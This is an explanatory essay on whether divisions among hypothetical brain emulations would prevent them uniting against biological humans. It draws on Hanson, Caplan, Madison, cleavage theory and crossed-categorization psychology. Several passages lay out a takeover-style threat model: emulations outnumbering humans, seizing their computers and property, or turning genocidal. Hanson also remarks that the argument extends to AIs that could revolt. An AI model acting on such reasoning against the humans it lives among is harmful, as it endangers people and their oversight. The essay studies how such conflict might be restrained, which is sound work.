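# Would divisions among brain emulations prevent a split between emulations and humans?

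## Emulated minds, their divisions and the fear of a single bloc

A brain emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one, but economists and futurists have worked out in some detail what might happen if emulations became cheap and numerous. One of their fears is that emulations might come to regard themselves as one people and biological humans as another. One reply is that emulations would quarrel among themselves, as humans do, and so would never act as one. The strength of that reply depends on what they would quarrel about and whether any humans would be on the same side as any emulations.

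### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there is none.

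An emulation would carry over a person's loyalties and resentments along with their memories. *Whole brain emulation*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists inherited human motives among the possible attractions of emulation over other kinds of AI, but adds that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that their motives might not survive in so alien a setting. Psychologists have measured group loyalty only in people with biological brains. Their findings apply to emulations only by inference, and the strength of that inference depends on how accurately an emulation copies the person.

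Human brain emulation is a long way off. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete wiring map by number of neurons. It covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which have about 166,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. The map lacks the exact strength of each connection, and Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full fly and zebrafish emulations are three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away.

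### Copying, speed and hardware

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, which he calls "ems". Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then uses standard economics and social science to work out what follows. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive, which looks much less likely to hold now than it did in 2016. The numbers below are therefore part of a hypothetical scenario, not observations.

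Loading an existing emulation onto blank hardware creates a second emulation with the same memories and habits, and their lives diverge from that moment. All the emulations copied from one original (the biological person whose brain was scanned) form a clan. An employer who can copy the best worker has little reason to hire the second best, so Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he gave a smaller number, saying that most emulations would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". Many would also be short-lived "spurs", Hanson's term for copies that start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end by its close.

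Emulations can also run at different speeds. Running one twice as fast costs roughly twice as much, and Hanson assumes they typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, an emulation experiences about 2.7 years in one calendar day. If a human pauses for ten seconds before answering a question, the emulation waits the equivalent of nearly three hours. An emulation can move to slower hardware for the conversation, but it falls behind its colleagues while it talks.

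Every emulation needs a computer that somebody owns. Hanson expects competition to push wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities, so most emulations would have little left after paying for them. Without strong law or good computer security, the computer's owner could slow an emulation down, switch it off or copy it. Hanson says most emulations would fear having their minds stolen, which could lead to torture or slavery. Some of the owners would be human. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a later exchange on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that biological humans could own most of the emulation economy for a while.

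Together with ordinary employment, these properties give emulations at least four things to divide over:

- **Speed.** A design team running at a thousand times human pace has little in common, day to day, with retired emulations running at human pace or slower.
- **Employer.** Two engine makers compete for one contract, and each has its own staff of emulations whose jobs depend on winning it.
- **Original.** Forty thousand copies of one lawyer compete for cases with forty thousand copies of another.
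- **Hardware owner.** Some emulations rent from a pension fund and others from a city government, and a rise in the fund's rents hurts only its own tenants.

Hanson expects emulation speeds to clump, with each clump about eight times as fast as the next, and faster emulations to have higher status, which amounts to a class system. He expects members of large clans to trust one another more than people now trust their families, and to discriminate against rarer clans. He also expects emulations to keep the familiar human divisions by region, age, sex and wealth, and to add a new one between those who remember the human era and those who do not.

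### Why a shared label can be enough

Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, set out what became known as social identity theory. People think of themselves partly as individuals and partly as members of groups, and when they think as members they tend to treat their own group better than others, a tendency psychologists call in-group bias. The best-known evidence comes from "minimal group" experiments, in which researchers sorted participants on a trivial basis, such as a taste for one painter over another, and asked them to divide small rewards between members of the two groups. Participants favoured their own group, though the groups had no old grievance and little was at stake. According to the review *Understanding and Improving Athlete Mental Health*, they tended to choose the split that put their group furthest ahead, even when another split would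 have given it more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes this favouritism to people's ability to think of themselves as "we" rather than "I".

Researchers disagree about how far this bias applies outside the laboratory. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its classic results, objects that the experimenters removed everything people normally use to divide things fairly (merit, need, past favours) and then gave participants a form that emphasised the contrast between groups. Many participants may have guessed what the form was for. A larger study, *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,783 people and found that the odds of a generous choice were nearly five times as high when it concerned their own group. The gap was smaller in countries with more effective governments. Because this study was also an experiment,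 it does not settle whether the bias applies in everyday life, but it does make the bias hard to dismiss as a quirk of one country or laboratory.

The theory does not specify which group will count as "we". An emulation would be at once a member of its clan, an employee, a tenant, a fast or slow thinker, and a mind that runs on a computer. Emulations could form a single bloc only if that last membership came to outweigh the others.

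### Caplan's prediction

In June 2016, Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, published a ten-point assessment of Hanson's book at Econlib. In the ninth point, he argued that if emulations are psychologically human-like, they "will probably do terrible things" to the first humans who meet them. Emulations live through years in a single day, so many of their generations fit inside one human generation, and each brings some risk of conflict. Caplan expected this risk to rise, because within a few of their own generations emulations would develop "a radically separate identity and social network". By then they would vastly outnumber humans, who would still hold most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy. He thought the resulting conflict could plausibly be genocidal.

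At a thousand times human speed, emulations would go through a twenty-five-year generation in nine days and three generations in under a month. Hanson's own scenario also includes much of what a separate social network would need. Humans stop working, so the two populations no longer meet on the job. Emulations crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans. A chat that lasts five minutes for a human lasts about three and a half days for a typical emulation.

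The meaning of "generation" is unclear here, though, because Hanson expects emulation children to be rare and most new workers to start as copies of adults. A copy made from a scan archived on the first day would wake up remembering human parents, friends and a body. If employers kept copying such scans, each new cohort would begin with its human attachments intact, and the drift that Caplan describes would start over. If they copied experienced emulations instead, decades of other experience would have overlaid those attachments. The second seems more likely, since Hanson expects employers to train one emulation and then copy it many times, but neither he nor Caplan settles the point.

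Caplan did not expect the bad outcome. His prediction was conditional on human-like emulations, and he thought employers would choose "robot-like" people to copy, which would leave humans in charge. In another Econlib (2016) post the following month, he compared emulations to farm animals bred for docility and saw little reason to fear an organised rebellion. Hanson disagreed about the docility. He replied on Overcoming Bias that workers in the past have varied a great deal in how much they would submit to, and that emulations somewhat more submissive than today's workers would still be similar enough to people for comparisons to hold. If Caplan is right about docility, a hostile bloc is unlikely. If Hanson is right, emulations would be human-like enough for Caplan's warning to apply. In that case, Hanson hopes that shared laws, markets and personal ties would make emulations reluctant to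 turn on humans.

In his ninth point, Caplan treats emulations as one population with one identity, but gives no reason why that identity would outweigh others. Hanson thought that most emulations, secure in their clan, would focus on identifying with their job, their team and the people around them. If so, the boundary between humans and emulations would be one dividing line among many. This supports the obvious reply to Caplan, but less strongly than it seems to, because dividing lines can fall in quite different places relative to humans.

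### Fragmentation and bridging

A hypothetical insurance firm has ten humans and ninety emulations. Its two departments, Claims and Sales, fight every year over a single bonus pool.

Suppose first that each department has five humans and forty-five emulations. The division between Claims and Sales is then a **crossed division**, meaning that each side includes both humans and emulations. When Claims wins the larger bonus, its humans and emulations celebrate together at the expense of the same mix in Sales.

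If all ten humans move to the board and the emulations stay where they were, forty-five to a department, the departments still quarrel over bonuses. But the quarrel is then a **nested division**, one that splits emulations from each other and puts no human on the same side as any emulation.

In the last version, all ninety emulations work in Claims and all ten humans work in Sales. This is an **aligned division**, because it matches the boundary between humans and emulations. Every argument about bonuses is also an argument between humans and emulations, so grievances about bonuses add to grievances between the two groups, and vice versa.

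A division can have two effects on a potential bloc. **Fragmentation** splits emulations into groups with competing interests, which makes it harder for them to act together. **Bridging** gives some humans and some emulations shared interests, and so a reason to protect each other. The crossed version of the firm causes both, the nested version causes only fragmentation, and the aligned version causes neither.

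The difference shows when a dispute concerns the boundary between emulations and humans. Suppose the board wants to halve the speed of every emulation in the firm to save electricity. In the nested firm, all ninety emulations lose. Years of fighting over bonuses may have left Claims and Sales too suspicious of each other to organise a joint protest, which would make the board safer. But that rivalry gives neither the emulations nor the board a reason to see the other's side. In the crossed firm, the proposal also hurts ten humans, whose departments will do less work and earn smaller bonuses. Those ten have their own reasons to object, and the emulations who work beside them can see that humans are objecting.

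Fragmentation alone is also weak protection because a fraction of the emulation bloc could still outmatch humans. If a bloc with a ninety-to-ten advantage split in half, each half would still have an advantage of forty-five to ten. In Hanson's scenario the imbalance is far greater, so even if the bloc broke into several hostile groups, several of them might each be strong enough to seize what humans own. The groups could also suspend their quarrel long enough to do it together.

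Fragmentation can, however, open the way to bridging, because rivals look for allies. In the nested firm, the board controls the money, so Claims might court some of its members and Sales might court others. If both succeeded, the division would become a crossed one. This can happen only while humans have something to offer, and Caplan's idle rentiers have little except property rights, which are worth something only as long as emulations respect them.

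A crossed division can also come to line up with the boundary between humans and emulations, through a process social scientists call sorting. If customers prefer to buy insurance from a human, the humans in the crossed firm may drift into Sales one by one until the departments match that boundary, though nobody planned it. Hanson expects all humans to stop working soon after emulations arrive. In this firm, that would instead turn the crossed division into a nested one, because the ninety emulations would still argue about bonuses while the ten humans lived off their shares.

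## Theories of why crossed divisions keep the peace, and why they may not

In the eighteenth century, people with property feared that a poor majority would vote as a bloc to take it from them. The humans in Caplan's scenario are in a similar position, since they are few, rich and no longer needed. Theorists have long argued that other divisions can keep such a majority from forming or acting. In some of their arguments these divisions fragment the majority, and in others they bridge the two sides.

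### From Madison to Lipset

James Madison (1787) discussed the problem in *The Federalist 10*, a defense of the proposed United States Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens who share a passion or interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens". Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction controls the vote, and Madison thought morality and religion too weak to restrain it. He also saw no way to stop factions from arising, because free people disagree and some own more than others.

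His remedy was a large republic, which contains more parties and interests than a small one, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for taking away other people's rights. If a majority did share such a motive, its members would find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. People who know they are planning something unjust distrust one another, and the distrust grows with the number who have to agree.

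This argument doesn't require anyone in the majority to have a friend or an interest among the minority. It relies on fragmentation without bridging, so it would apply equally to the nested insurance firm and the crossed one. It also depends on the number of separate interests, which may have little to do with the size of the population. Even in a world of billions of emulations, if most belonged to a thousand clans, and the members of each clan trusted one another as much as Hanson expects, a thousand representatives could meet in one place and speak for nearly everyone. Madison also counted on distance to keep conspirators apart, whereas Hanson's emulations live packed into a few cities.

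The German sociologist Georg Simmel turned to the individual. His *Soziologie* (1908) deals with social circles that intersect, so that one person belongs to several groups with different members. A nurse might work with one set of people, worship with another and live among a third. The American sociologist Edward Alsworth Ross brought the idea to bear on conflict. Goodin (1975), in *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Social Conflict*, cites Ross's *The Principles of Sociology* (1920), along with Simmel, for the view that crossing divisions moderate social conflict. ("Cleavage" is political scientists' word for a lasting social division that can organise conflict.)

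Coser (1956) suggested in *The Functions of Social Conflict* that crossed divisions might keep the peace because people in an open society take part in many conflicts, each involving only part of their lives, so no single division absorbs all their energy. He tentatively proposed a general rule that the more conflicts a society has, the less intense each will be. He thought the danger was greatest in close-knit groups that suppress their quarrels, because grievances pile up and then come out together.

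Coser argued that conflict helps hold a group together only when the two sides still accept the basic terms of their relationship. When they no longer share the values that make the system legitimate, conflict threatens to tear it apart. Both sides in a dispute over bonuses accept that they are employees with a claim to be paid. That shared assumption is missing when the dispute is over whether emulations are people or property, and even many disputes over bonuses might do little to soften that one.

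Seymour Martin Lipset applied the idea to voters and democratic stability in *Political Man* (1960). *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict* (Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) quotes his claim that a man whose groups all push him toward the same political choice is much less likely to tolerate other opinions. Lipset argued that when conflicting forces pull on a large part of the population, those people have an interest in keeping political conflict mild. He specified that the affiliations had to be politically relevant. Belonging to a chess club, for example, will not moderate people's politics if it has no effect on how they vote.

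### Three ways that crossing could restrain a conflict

Gordon and colleagues separate a sociological explanation, based on sympathy and communication, from a political one, based on sharing power. The sociological explanation is worth dividing further, because a person can have friends on the other side without having interests there, or interests there without friends. This gives three mechanisms: ties to people on the other side, conflicting loyalties within one person, and shifting coalitions.

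Suppose a city assembly is about to vote on a motion to seize, without payment, every computer that humans own. Ines, an emulation, rents one of those computers and would never pay rent again if the motion passed.

Ties could keep her from voting for the motion if she has worked for years beside a human called Paul, who lives on the rent from a few machines. She knows what the motion would do to him, and she hears his side before she votes. She may also warn him, which would make it harder to keep a plan secret. All this requires regular contact, and it requires her to extend her concern for Paul to other humans. She might instead ask the assembly to exempt him and still vote for the motion.

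Now suppose that Ines knows no humans but has put her savings into a company that leases computers from human owners. She gains from the motion as a tenant and loses as an investor. Since she loses something whichever way she votes, she has reason to prefer a compromise, such as a limit on rents. This mechanism works without friendship, but it requires two memberships that give her opposing interests on the same question, and both must matter to her. If her clan were a superorganism of the kind Carl Shulman suggests, her savings might matter little compared with the clan's decision. People with divided loyalties may also stay away from the vote, which would leave the decision to people whose loyalties are undivided.

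Finally, suppose Ines has neither the friend nor the savings. She belongs to a party of slow emulations, and next year the assembly will vote on whether fast emulations may buy up the city's electricity. Her party will need the humans' votes to stop them. If it helps ruin the humans now, it loses an ally. It also helps establish that a majority may take whatever it likes from a minority, and next year the slow emulations could be the minority. Her party therefore has a selfish reason to leave the humans alone. This reason holds only while different questions produce different majorities and the losers of one vote can still take part in later ones. A party that expects to remove the humans from politics for good has less reason to keep their support.

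Goodin describes an electoral version of the coalition argument. A socialist party with both Protestant and Catholic supporters cannot take an extreme position on religion without driving some of them away. In the same way, a party with human and emulation supporters would have to be moderate about human property if it needed the human votes. But if emulations outnumbered humans a thousand to one and every emulation had a vote, losing all its human supporters would barely reduce the party's vote. Cheap copying would leave voting rules open to dispute in any case, since a clan could gain votes by making more copies of itself.

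### Hanson on why short people do not revolt

Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, written long before *The Age of Em*, argues for expecting peace. ("Upload" was his earlier word for an emulation.) The essay asks what would happen if uploads decided to take over by force, refusing to repay their loans and seizing other people's capital. Hanson compares this to our children taking over and refusing to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, and to short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people.

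Hanson says most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members could coordinate, yet such revolts are rare. He gives two reasons why short people, for example, don't kill all the tall people. First, if they did so tonight, "all the blond people might go next week", and nobody knows where the killing would stop. Second, short people are mixed throughout society, and some of their best friends are tall.

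The remark about best friends relies on ties, and the one about blond people relies on shifting coalitions. A short blond man who joins in tonight's killing helps to show that a majority can murder a minority and get away with it. Next week the majority may form around hair colour, with him in the minority.

His fear makes sense as long as the short people differ in hair colour, even if no tall people are blond. Nested divisions could therefore give emulations some reason to leave humans alone, because slow emulations, or members of a small clan, might worry that they would be next. But this worry would restrain them only if they believed that the rule protecting humans also protects them. Emulations who thought of humans as a wholly different kind of being might not think that robbing humans set a precedent for robbing emulations, just as farmers who slaughter cattle do not usually worry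 that their neighbours will come for them next.

The comparison with height has another weakness. Height varies gradually, few people treat it as an important part of who they are, and no institution sorts people by it. Short people may be peaceful mainly because they do not think of themselves as a group. The boundary between humans and emulations is much sharper.

Hanson writes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. Neighbouring nations have gone to war, ethnic minorities have revolted against governments run by other ethnic groups, and slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. All three mechanisms are weak in such cases. Few people have friends or interests on the other side. Where place, culture and wealth all divide people the same way, the same groups oppose each other on every question, so coalitions seldom shift. Hanson presents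 these examples as familiar history and does not count cases, though *Ethnicity, class, and civil war* (2016) reports results from over 100 countries that support a related theory.

He concludes that the best way to keep the peace is to integrate uploads as fully as possible:

- They should live and work with ordinary people. This would create ties.
- They should lend to ordinary people and trade with them through the same institutions. An upload who has lent money to humans, or who depends on the courts that enforce human contracts, has something to lose if others rob them. This would create conflicting loyalties, and shared courts would also make any attack on human property a precedent that uploads had reason to fear.
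- Governments should not banish uploads to space, the seas or the attic, tax them especially heavily, or treat them as property. Each of these policies would add a grievance that follows the boundary between uploads and humans exactly.

Hanson adds in a note that a similar argument applies to artificial intelligences capable of wanting to revolt.

Other parts of the essay make this advice look hard to follow. Hanson imagines uploads with bodies about seven millimetres tall that move about 260 times faster than humans, with billions of them in a single high-rise building. He also expects that most humans could stop working and still grow richer. It is not obvious where a retired human and such an upload would meet, or how they would become friends.

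Debt is a more serious problem because most creditors would be humans and most debtors uploads, which would make it an aligned division. In Hanson's scenario, uploads borrow money to buy their own brains and bodies, and a large part of their wages goes to repaying the loans. Humans do well partly because they own shares in the lending firms. Madison lists creditors and debtors among the standing factions, and an "abolition of debts" among the wicked projects he hoped a large republic would keep from spreading. Uploads could cross the division by buying shares in the lenders, but on wages near subsistence they would have little to invest.

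Wealth in general is harder to classify. The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay's treatment of inequality, and he and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hanson replies that it is unclear who the deserving poor would be. People could be human or upload, rich or poor, and copied rarely or often, which makes eight possible classes. If all eight had plenty of members, wealth would be a crossed division.

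But Hanson also says that humans would have far larger incomes per head, so there might be few rich uploads. The copies willing to work for the least would be the poorest individuals, though they would belong to the largest clans, which Hanson ranks as the richest. An upload who thinks of herself as a poor individual has a reason to vote for taking property from the rich, which could divide uploads from humans. If she thinks of herself as part of a wealthy clan, she has a reason to vote against it, which could unite some uploads with humans.

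### When crossing makes matters worse

Gordon and colleagues collect three objections to the claim that crossed divisions produce stability. A coalition can shut a minority out indefinitely even where divisions cross. The divisions may differ in importance, so that a minority has influence only on questions nobody cares about. And permanent losers may keep quiet because rebelling would hurt them too much, in which case the crossed divisions aren't what keeps the peace. Humans outnumbered by emulations might keep quiet for the same reason.

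Scholars also disagree about how important each division needs to be. Dahl argued in 1966 that crossing helps only if some divisions matter less than others. Rabushka and Shepsle argued in 1972 that a second division can moderate the first only if people care about it politically. The two claims are compatible if the second division has to matter, but less than the first, though how much less remains open.

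Gordon and colleagues tested the coalition argument with a mathematical model. Three groups of equal size each have a preferred policy on two issues, which the model treats as a point on a map. The two groups closest together form a government and set policy halfway between their points. The excluded group's discontent is the distance from its point to that policy. They measure crossing as the share of pairs of groups that agree on one issue and disagree on the other.

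A simple example illustrates the traditional argument. If A is at (0, 0) and B and C are both at (1, 1), no pair agrees on one issue and disagrees on the other, so crossing is zero. B and C govern, policy is (1, 1), and A is √2, or about 1.41, away from it. If C moves to (0, 1), it agrees with A on the first issue and with B on the second, and crossing rises to two thirds. If C still governs with B, policy moves to (½, 1), and A's distance from it falls to about 1.12. C is now as close to A as to B, so A also has a chance of being in government.

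It holds here because people can only agree completely or disagree by a fixed amount. Let the size of disagreements vary, and the result can reverse. Keep A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 1), and put C further away, so that A and B always govern and set policy at (½, ½):

| C's preferred policy | Crossing | C's distance from actual policy |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | 0 | 2.92 |
| (−2, 1) | 1/3 | 2.55 |
| (0, 4) | 1/3 | 3.54 |

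In the second row, C has come to agree with B on the second issue, and its discontent has fallen. In the third row, C has come to agree with A on the first issue but has moved two units further out on the second. Crossing has increased by as much as in the second row, but C is more discontented than it was at the start. Similarly, if humans and some emulations came to agree about wages but moved much further apart about whether anyone may copy a mind without permission, the humans could end up angrier even though a measure of crossing had risen.

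One way to make fuller use of crossed divisions might be to let a different coalition decide each issue. Gordon and colleagues find that this can reduce the discontent of the unhappiest group, but increases it under some conditions. It can also produce policies that some groups would like to change and no group would object to changing.

The importance of an issue can also change quickly. Gordon and colleagues give the example of the United States between 1828 and 1854. Economic questions dominated national politics at first, and the Whig party had both pro-slavery and anti-slavery members. Southern Whigs could side with Democrats over slavery and oppose them over a national bank. By 1853–54, slavery had overtaken the economy as the main issue. The Whigs collapsed, the anti-slavery Republicans replaced them, and the parties were now divided over slavery. The Civil War began in 1861. People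 still disagreed about economics, but those disagreements no longer united people on opposite sides of the slavery question.

### Quarrels inside, unity outside

Anthropologists have described societies in which constant internal quarrels do not prevent united action. In Evans-Pritchard's 1940 account of the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of what is now South Sudan, subgroups feud with one another but unite against outsiders, a pattern anthropologists call segmentary opposition. Two neighbouring villages might fight over a pasture, then set the quarrel aside and join forces when a third village attacks either of them. If strangers attack the district, all three villages fight side by side.

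Emulation society could easily take this shape. Two copies of one lawyer might compete for a promotion, then work together to beat a rival clan of lawyers. The two clans of lawyers might then join to stop a clan of accountants from taking over contract work. If the next dispute were with humans, the lawyers and accountants would be on the same side. Years of fighting between the clans would therefore not show that they could never cooperate.

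Murphy's 1957 study of the Mundurucú, an Amazonian people in Brazil, suggests that ties across a society's internal divisions can bring peace inside it but war with outsiders. For example, if the sons of two villages marry into each other's families, a raid by one village on the other would set brother against brother, so the villagers avoid it. If nobody has married into a third village, the men of the first two can raid it together without hurting any relatives, and they are more likely to do so because they are at peace with each other.

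Among emulations, clan and employer could work as family and village do. Suppose the insurance firm's ninety emulations come from two clans, each with members in both Claims and Sales, while the ten humans all sit on the board. Clan loyalty then makes the departments less willing to fight each other, and department loyalty does the same for the clans. These divisions cross each other, but both are still nested within the emulation side. The emulations would be more united than if each department had its own clan, but no closer to the humans.

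This undermines the idea that more divisions among emulations would make humans safer. Emulations would split into hostile camps if their divisions coincided, but divisions that crossed would bind them together through the same mechanisms that sociologists from Simmel onward thought would bind a whole society. Hanson's scenario suggests that emulations would be bound together, since members of a large clan would work for many employers. But one study of one people cannot show how strong the effect would be.

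An outside enemy can have a similar effect on a group with few internal ties. Simmel, in *The Sociology of Conflict*, argued that struggle changes the inner structure of each party as well as the relation between them. According to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, a group at peace can leave a lot to its local branches, but it has to centralise and concentrate its energies once a struggle breaks out. Fighting a common opponent also brings together people who could not cooperate in peacetime. They suppress their differences until the struggle ends, and the winning side often splits afterwards. If emulations united against humans and won, a later split among the emulations would come too late to help the humans.

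Coser held the same view of outside conflict, in the book where he praises crossing conflicts. Groups in a continuing struggle demand full commitment from their members and tolerate little dissent, which is nearly the opposite of the part-time involvement he thought kept conflicts mild. A later review, *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), lists further effects that past research suggests, including stereotyping of both sides and a greater willingness to sacrifice oneself for the group. A law allowing owners to delete any emulation at will would threaten every clan and every employer's staff at once. It would give emulations the common motive that Madison hoped variety would prevent, and Ines would find it harder to keep her human friends or investments without looking disloyal.

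Even a threatened group may not stay united. Coser noted that when disagreement breaks out in such a group, the group tends to split or force the dissenters out. If human governments threatened all emulations equally, dissenting emulations would have nowhere to go.

Leaders can also cut ties between groups on purpose. Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, describe how European churches and socialist parties built separate networks of organisations for their supporters. Church movements had their own schools, unions, sports clubs and newspapers. In the Netherlands, Catholics, orthodox Protestants and secular liberals lived in such separate "pillars" for close to a century without a civil war, so separation does not lead to violence by itself. But elsewhere, attempts to repress socialists and unions drove working-class organisations into isolation,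 and the resulting hostility brought several countries close to civil war in the 1920s and 1930s.

Relations later softened, and Lipset and Rokkan think the most important reason may have been that working-class parties gained a secure place in local and national government. This gives some support to Hanson's advice against segregating uploads, and suggests that integration might also require political representation. But European workers spoke the same languages as their opponents and lived at the same speed. Emulations could end up with separate clubs and newspapers without any leader planning it, because humans would be too slow to take part.

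### Where the theories part

Coser's many crossing conflicts, the feuding Nuer and the peaceful Mundurucú villages can all be consistent, because they differ in whether the divisions cross the main boundary or stay on one side of it. If humans and emulations belong to the same professions, parties and investment funds, then ties, conflicting loyalties and shifting coalitions can all restrain a conflict between them. If every division is among emulations alone, the same mechanisms restrain only conflicts among emulations, and may leave them better able to act together. Humans would then have to rely on Madison's obstacles to coordination, which a common threat could remove, and on emulations' fear of being the next target, which restrains only those who think that a rule protecting humans also protects them.

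## Experiments that cross two artificial group memberships

In the crossed insurance firm, an emulation in Claims has four kinds of colleague: emulations in Claims, emulations in Sales, humans in Claims and humans in Sales. Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how people treat four such kinds of others, mostly using groups that matter far less than these, in a design they call crossed categorization. The experimenter places each participant in one of two groups on each of two dimensions, such as red or blue and circle or square, then asks the participant to judge or reward other people. Each of these people, or targets, may share both groups with the participant (a "double in-group" member), only the first or only the second (the two kinds of "mixed" target), or neither (a "double out-group" member). Other participants usually go through the same procedure with only one dimension, which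 psychologists call simple categorization.

Artificial groups have no history, so an experimenter who assigns people to them at random can be fairly confident that the grouping itself caused any bias. But the participants usually have no friends or investments in the other group, and they face no later vote. The three mechanisms that might protect Paul and his computers (ties, conflicting loyalties and shifting coalitions) therefore have little chance to operate. These experiments test the more basic idea that sharing one group with an outsider makes that person seem less of an outsider.

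### Red pens and blue pens

The idea came from the psychologist Willem Doise. People who sort others into categories tend to exaggerate the differences between categories and the similarities within each. Suppose a boy with a red pen is playing with girls and boys, some with red pens and some with blue. When he thinks about gender, he exaggerates how much he differs from the girls, but when he thinks about pens, he exaggerates how much he resembles everyone with a red one, including some of the girls. According to Brown's *Prejudice* (1995), Doise expected these distortions to work against each other and so reduce or even abolish the bias.

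*Crossed category memberships in intergroup relations* (Deschamps and Doise, 1978) reported two experiments. In one, teenage girls rated groups on stereotyped traits. Half rated "young people" against "adults" and "males" against "females". The other half rated combinations, such as "young females". The girls who rated combinations saw smaller differences between the age groups and between the sexes.

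In the other experiment, boys and girls played games around a rectangular table, with boys along two sides and girls along the other two. In the crossed condition, the experimenter first gave red pens to the boys on one side and the girls on the side next to them, and blue pens to everyone else. The experimenter casually remarked that there was now a red group and a blue group. The children then estimated how well each child had done. Without the pens, each sex thought it had done better than the other. With the pens, this bias disappeared, and children rated those who differed from them in both sex and colour as highly as those who shared both.

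That last result goes beyond what Doise's reasoning predicts. A boy with a red pen shares neither group with a girl who has a blue one, so there is no similarity to offset the differences. Later experiments have mostly found the opposite for people who differ on both memberships.

Brown and Turner (1979) suspected that gender and pen colour had not mattered equally to the children, so they crossed two artificial groups instead. They randomly assigned 139 schoolchildren aged twelve and thirteen to five conditions, with about 28 in each. One condition used simple categorization, and the other four used crossed categorization. In three of the crossed conditions, children rated people who shared both their groups and either people who shared only the first, people who shared only the second, or people who shared neither. In the fourth, they rated everybody. Bias appeared with crossed categorization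 but not with simple categorization, and was greatest when children compared people who shared both groups with people who shared neither. When they rated everybody, the bias was not statistically significant.

This result is awkward for both sides because simple categorization had produced no detectable bias for crossing to reduce. Brown later wrote that other researchers had generally failed to reproduce the bias against people who shared only one group with the participant, but had reproduced the larger bias against people who shared neither.

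Norbert Vanbeselaere published one crossed experiment in 1987 and another, with a literature review, in 1991. Gaertner and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing intergroup bias*, cite the 1987 experiment among several that formed new groups out of members of old ones, and suggest that doing so can make the old division less prominent in people's minds. Brown calls the 1991 work perhaps the most definitive set of laboratory studies on the subject. It used two categories of equal importance, and participants showed almost no bias against people who shared at least one group with them, but seemed to show more bias against people who shared neither.

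Vanbeselaere (1991), *The Different Effects of Simple and Crossed Categorizations*, considers whether these effects come from category differentiation, which is Doise's explanation, or from differences in how salient the categories are. Vanbeselaere used the data to criticise Turner's 1981 version of social identity theory. If crossing works because opposite distortions cancel, it should keep working for as long as the memberships overlap. If it works because people stop thinking about the original division, a reminder of that division could undo the effect, especially one as strong as a proposal to halve the speed of every emulation.

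Weakening a division in people's minds may not be enough to make them treat each other better. Vescio, Judd and Kwan (2004), in *The crossed-categorization hypothesis*, pointed out that nobody had measured both how strongly people categorize others and how biased they are in the same experiment. They ran two experiments that measured both, one crossing race with gender and the other crossing relationship status with the size of a person's home town. In each, participants sorted others by category less strongly when the categories crossed, but the researchers found no evidence that bias fell.

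### Patterns of bias

A judge's treatment of the four kinds of target can follow several patterns. The table below uses invented scores to show how an emulation in Claims might rate her colleagues under each pattern. The last column gives the average penalty for being human, which is her average score for the two kinds of emulation minus her average score for the two kinds of human.

| Pattern | Emulation in Claims | Emulation in Sales | Human in Claims | Human in Sales | Penalty for being human |
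|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each shared group helps | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Human–emulation boundary dominates | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Department dominates | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Favour only the double in-group | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reject only the double out-group | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Equal treatment | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Three of the patterns give the same average penalty of 1 but would produce very different firms. If emulations favour only the double in-group, an emulation in Claims is equally cold to the human at the next desk, the emulations in Sales and the humans in Sales, so there is fragmentation without bridging. If emulations reject only the double out-group, they get on well with each other across departments, so there is no fragmentation. But each human is on good terms with the forty-five emulations in his own department, who might speak up for him. The additive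 pattern produces a little fragmentation and a little bridging.

If the boundary between humans and emulations dominates, the departments make no difference. Hewstone, Islam and Judd found that religion strongly dominated in this way in their 1993 studies in Bangladesh. If department dominates, humans are as safe in the firm as they would be under equal treatment, though the two departments are still hostile to each other.

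In *Social categorisation* (The Psychologist, 2002), a review of his own research, Richard Crisp treats the additive pattern as the default. Fairly small changes can produce a different pattern. In one experiment with artificial groups, Crisp and Hewstone told some participants that they had done well on a vigilance test. Those participants rated all four kinds of target about equally, while participants given neutral feedback showed the additive pattern.

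In another experiment, English women held a name in mind, such as "Rachel Whitehouse" or "Aled Thomas", while they judged whether words were positive or negative. Before each word, the computer flashed another word for a twentieth of a second. When the flashed word was "we", the women responded faster to positive words if the name suggested someone who shared their sex, nationality or both. Only the names of Welsh men didn't have this effect, which is the pattern of rejecting only the double out-group.

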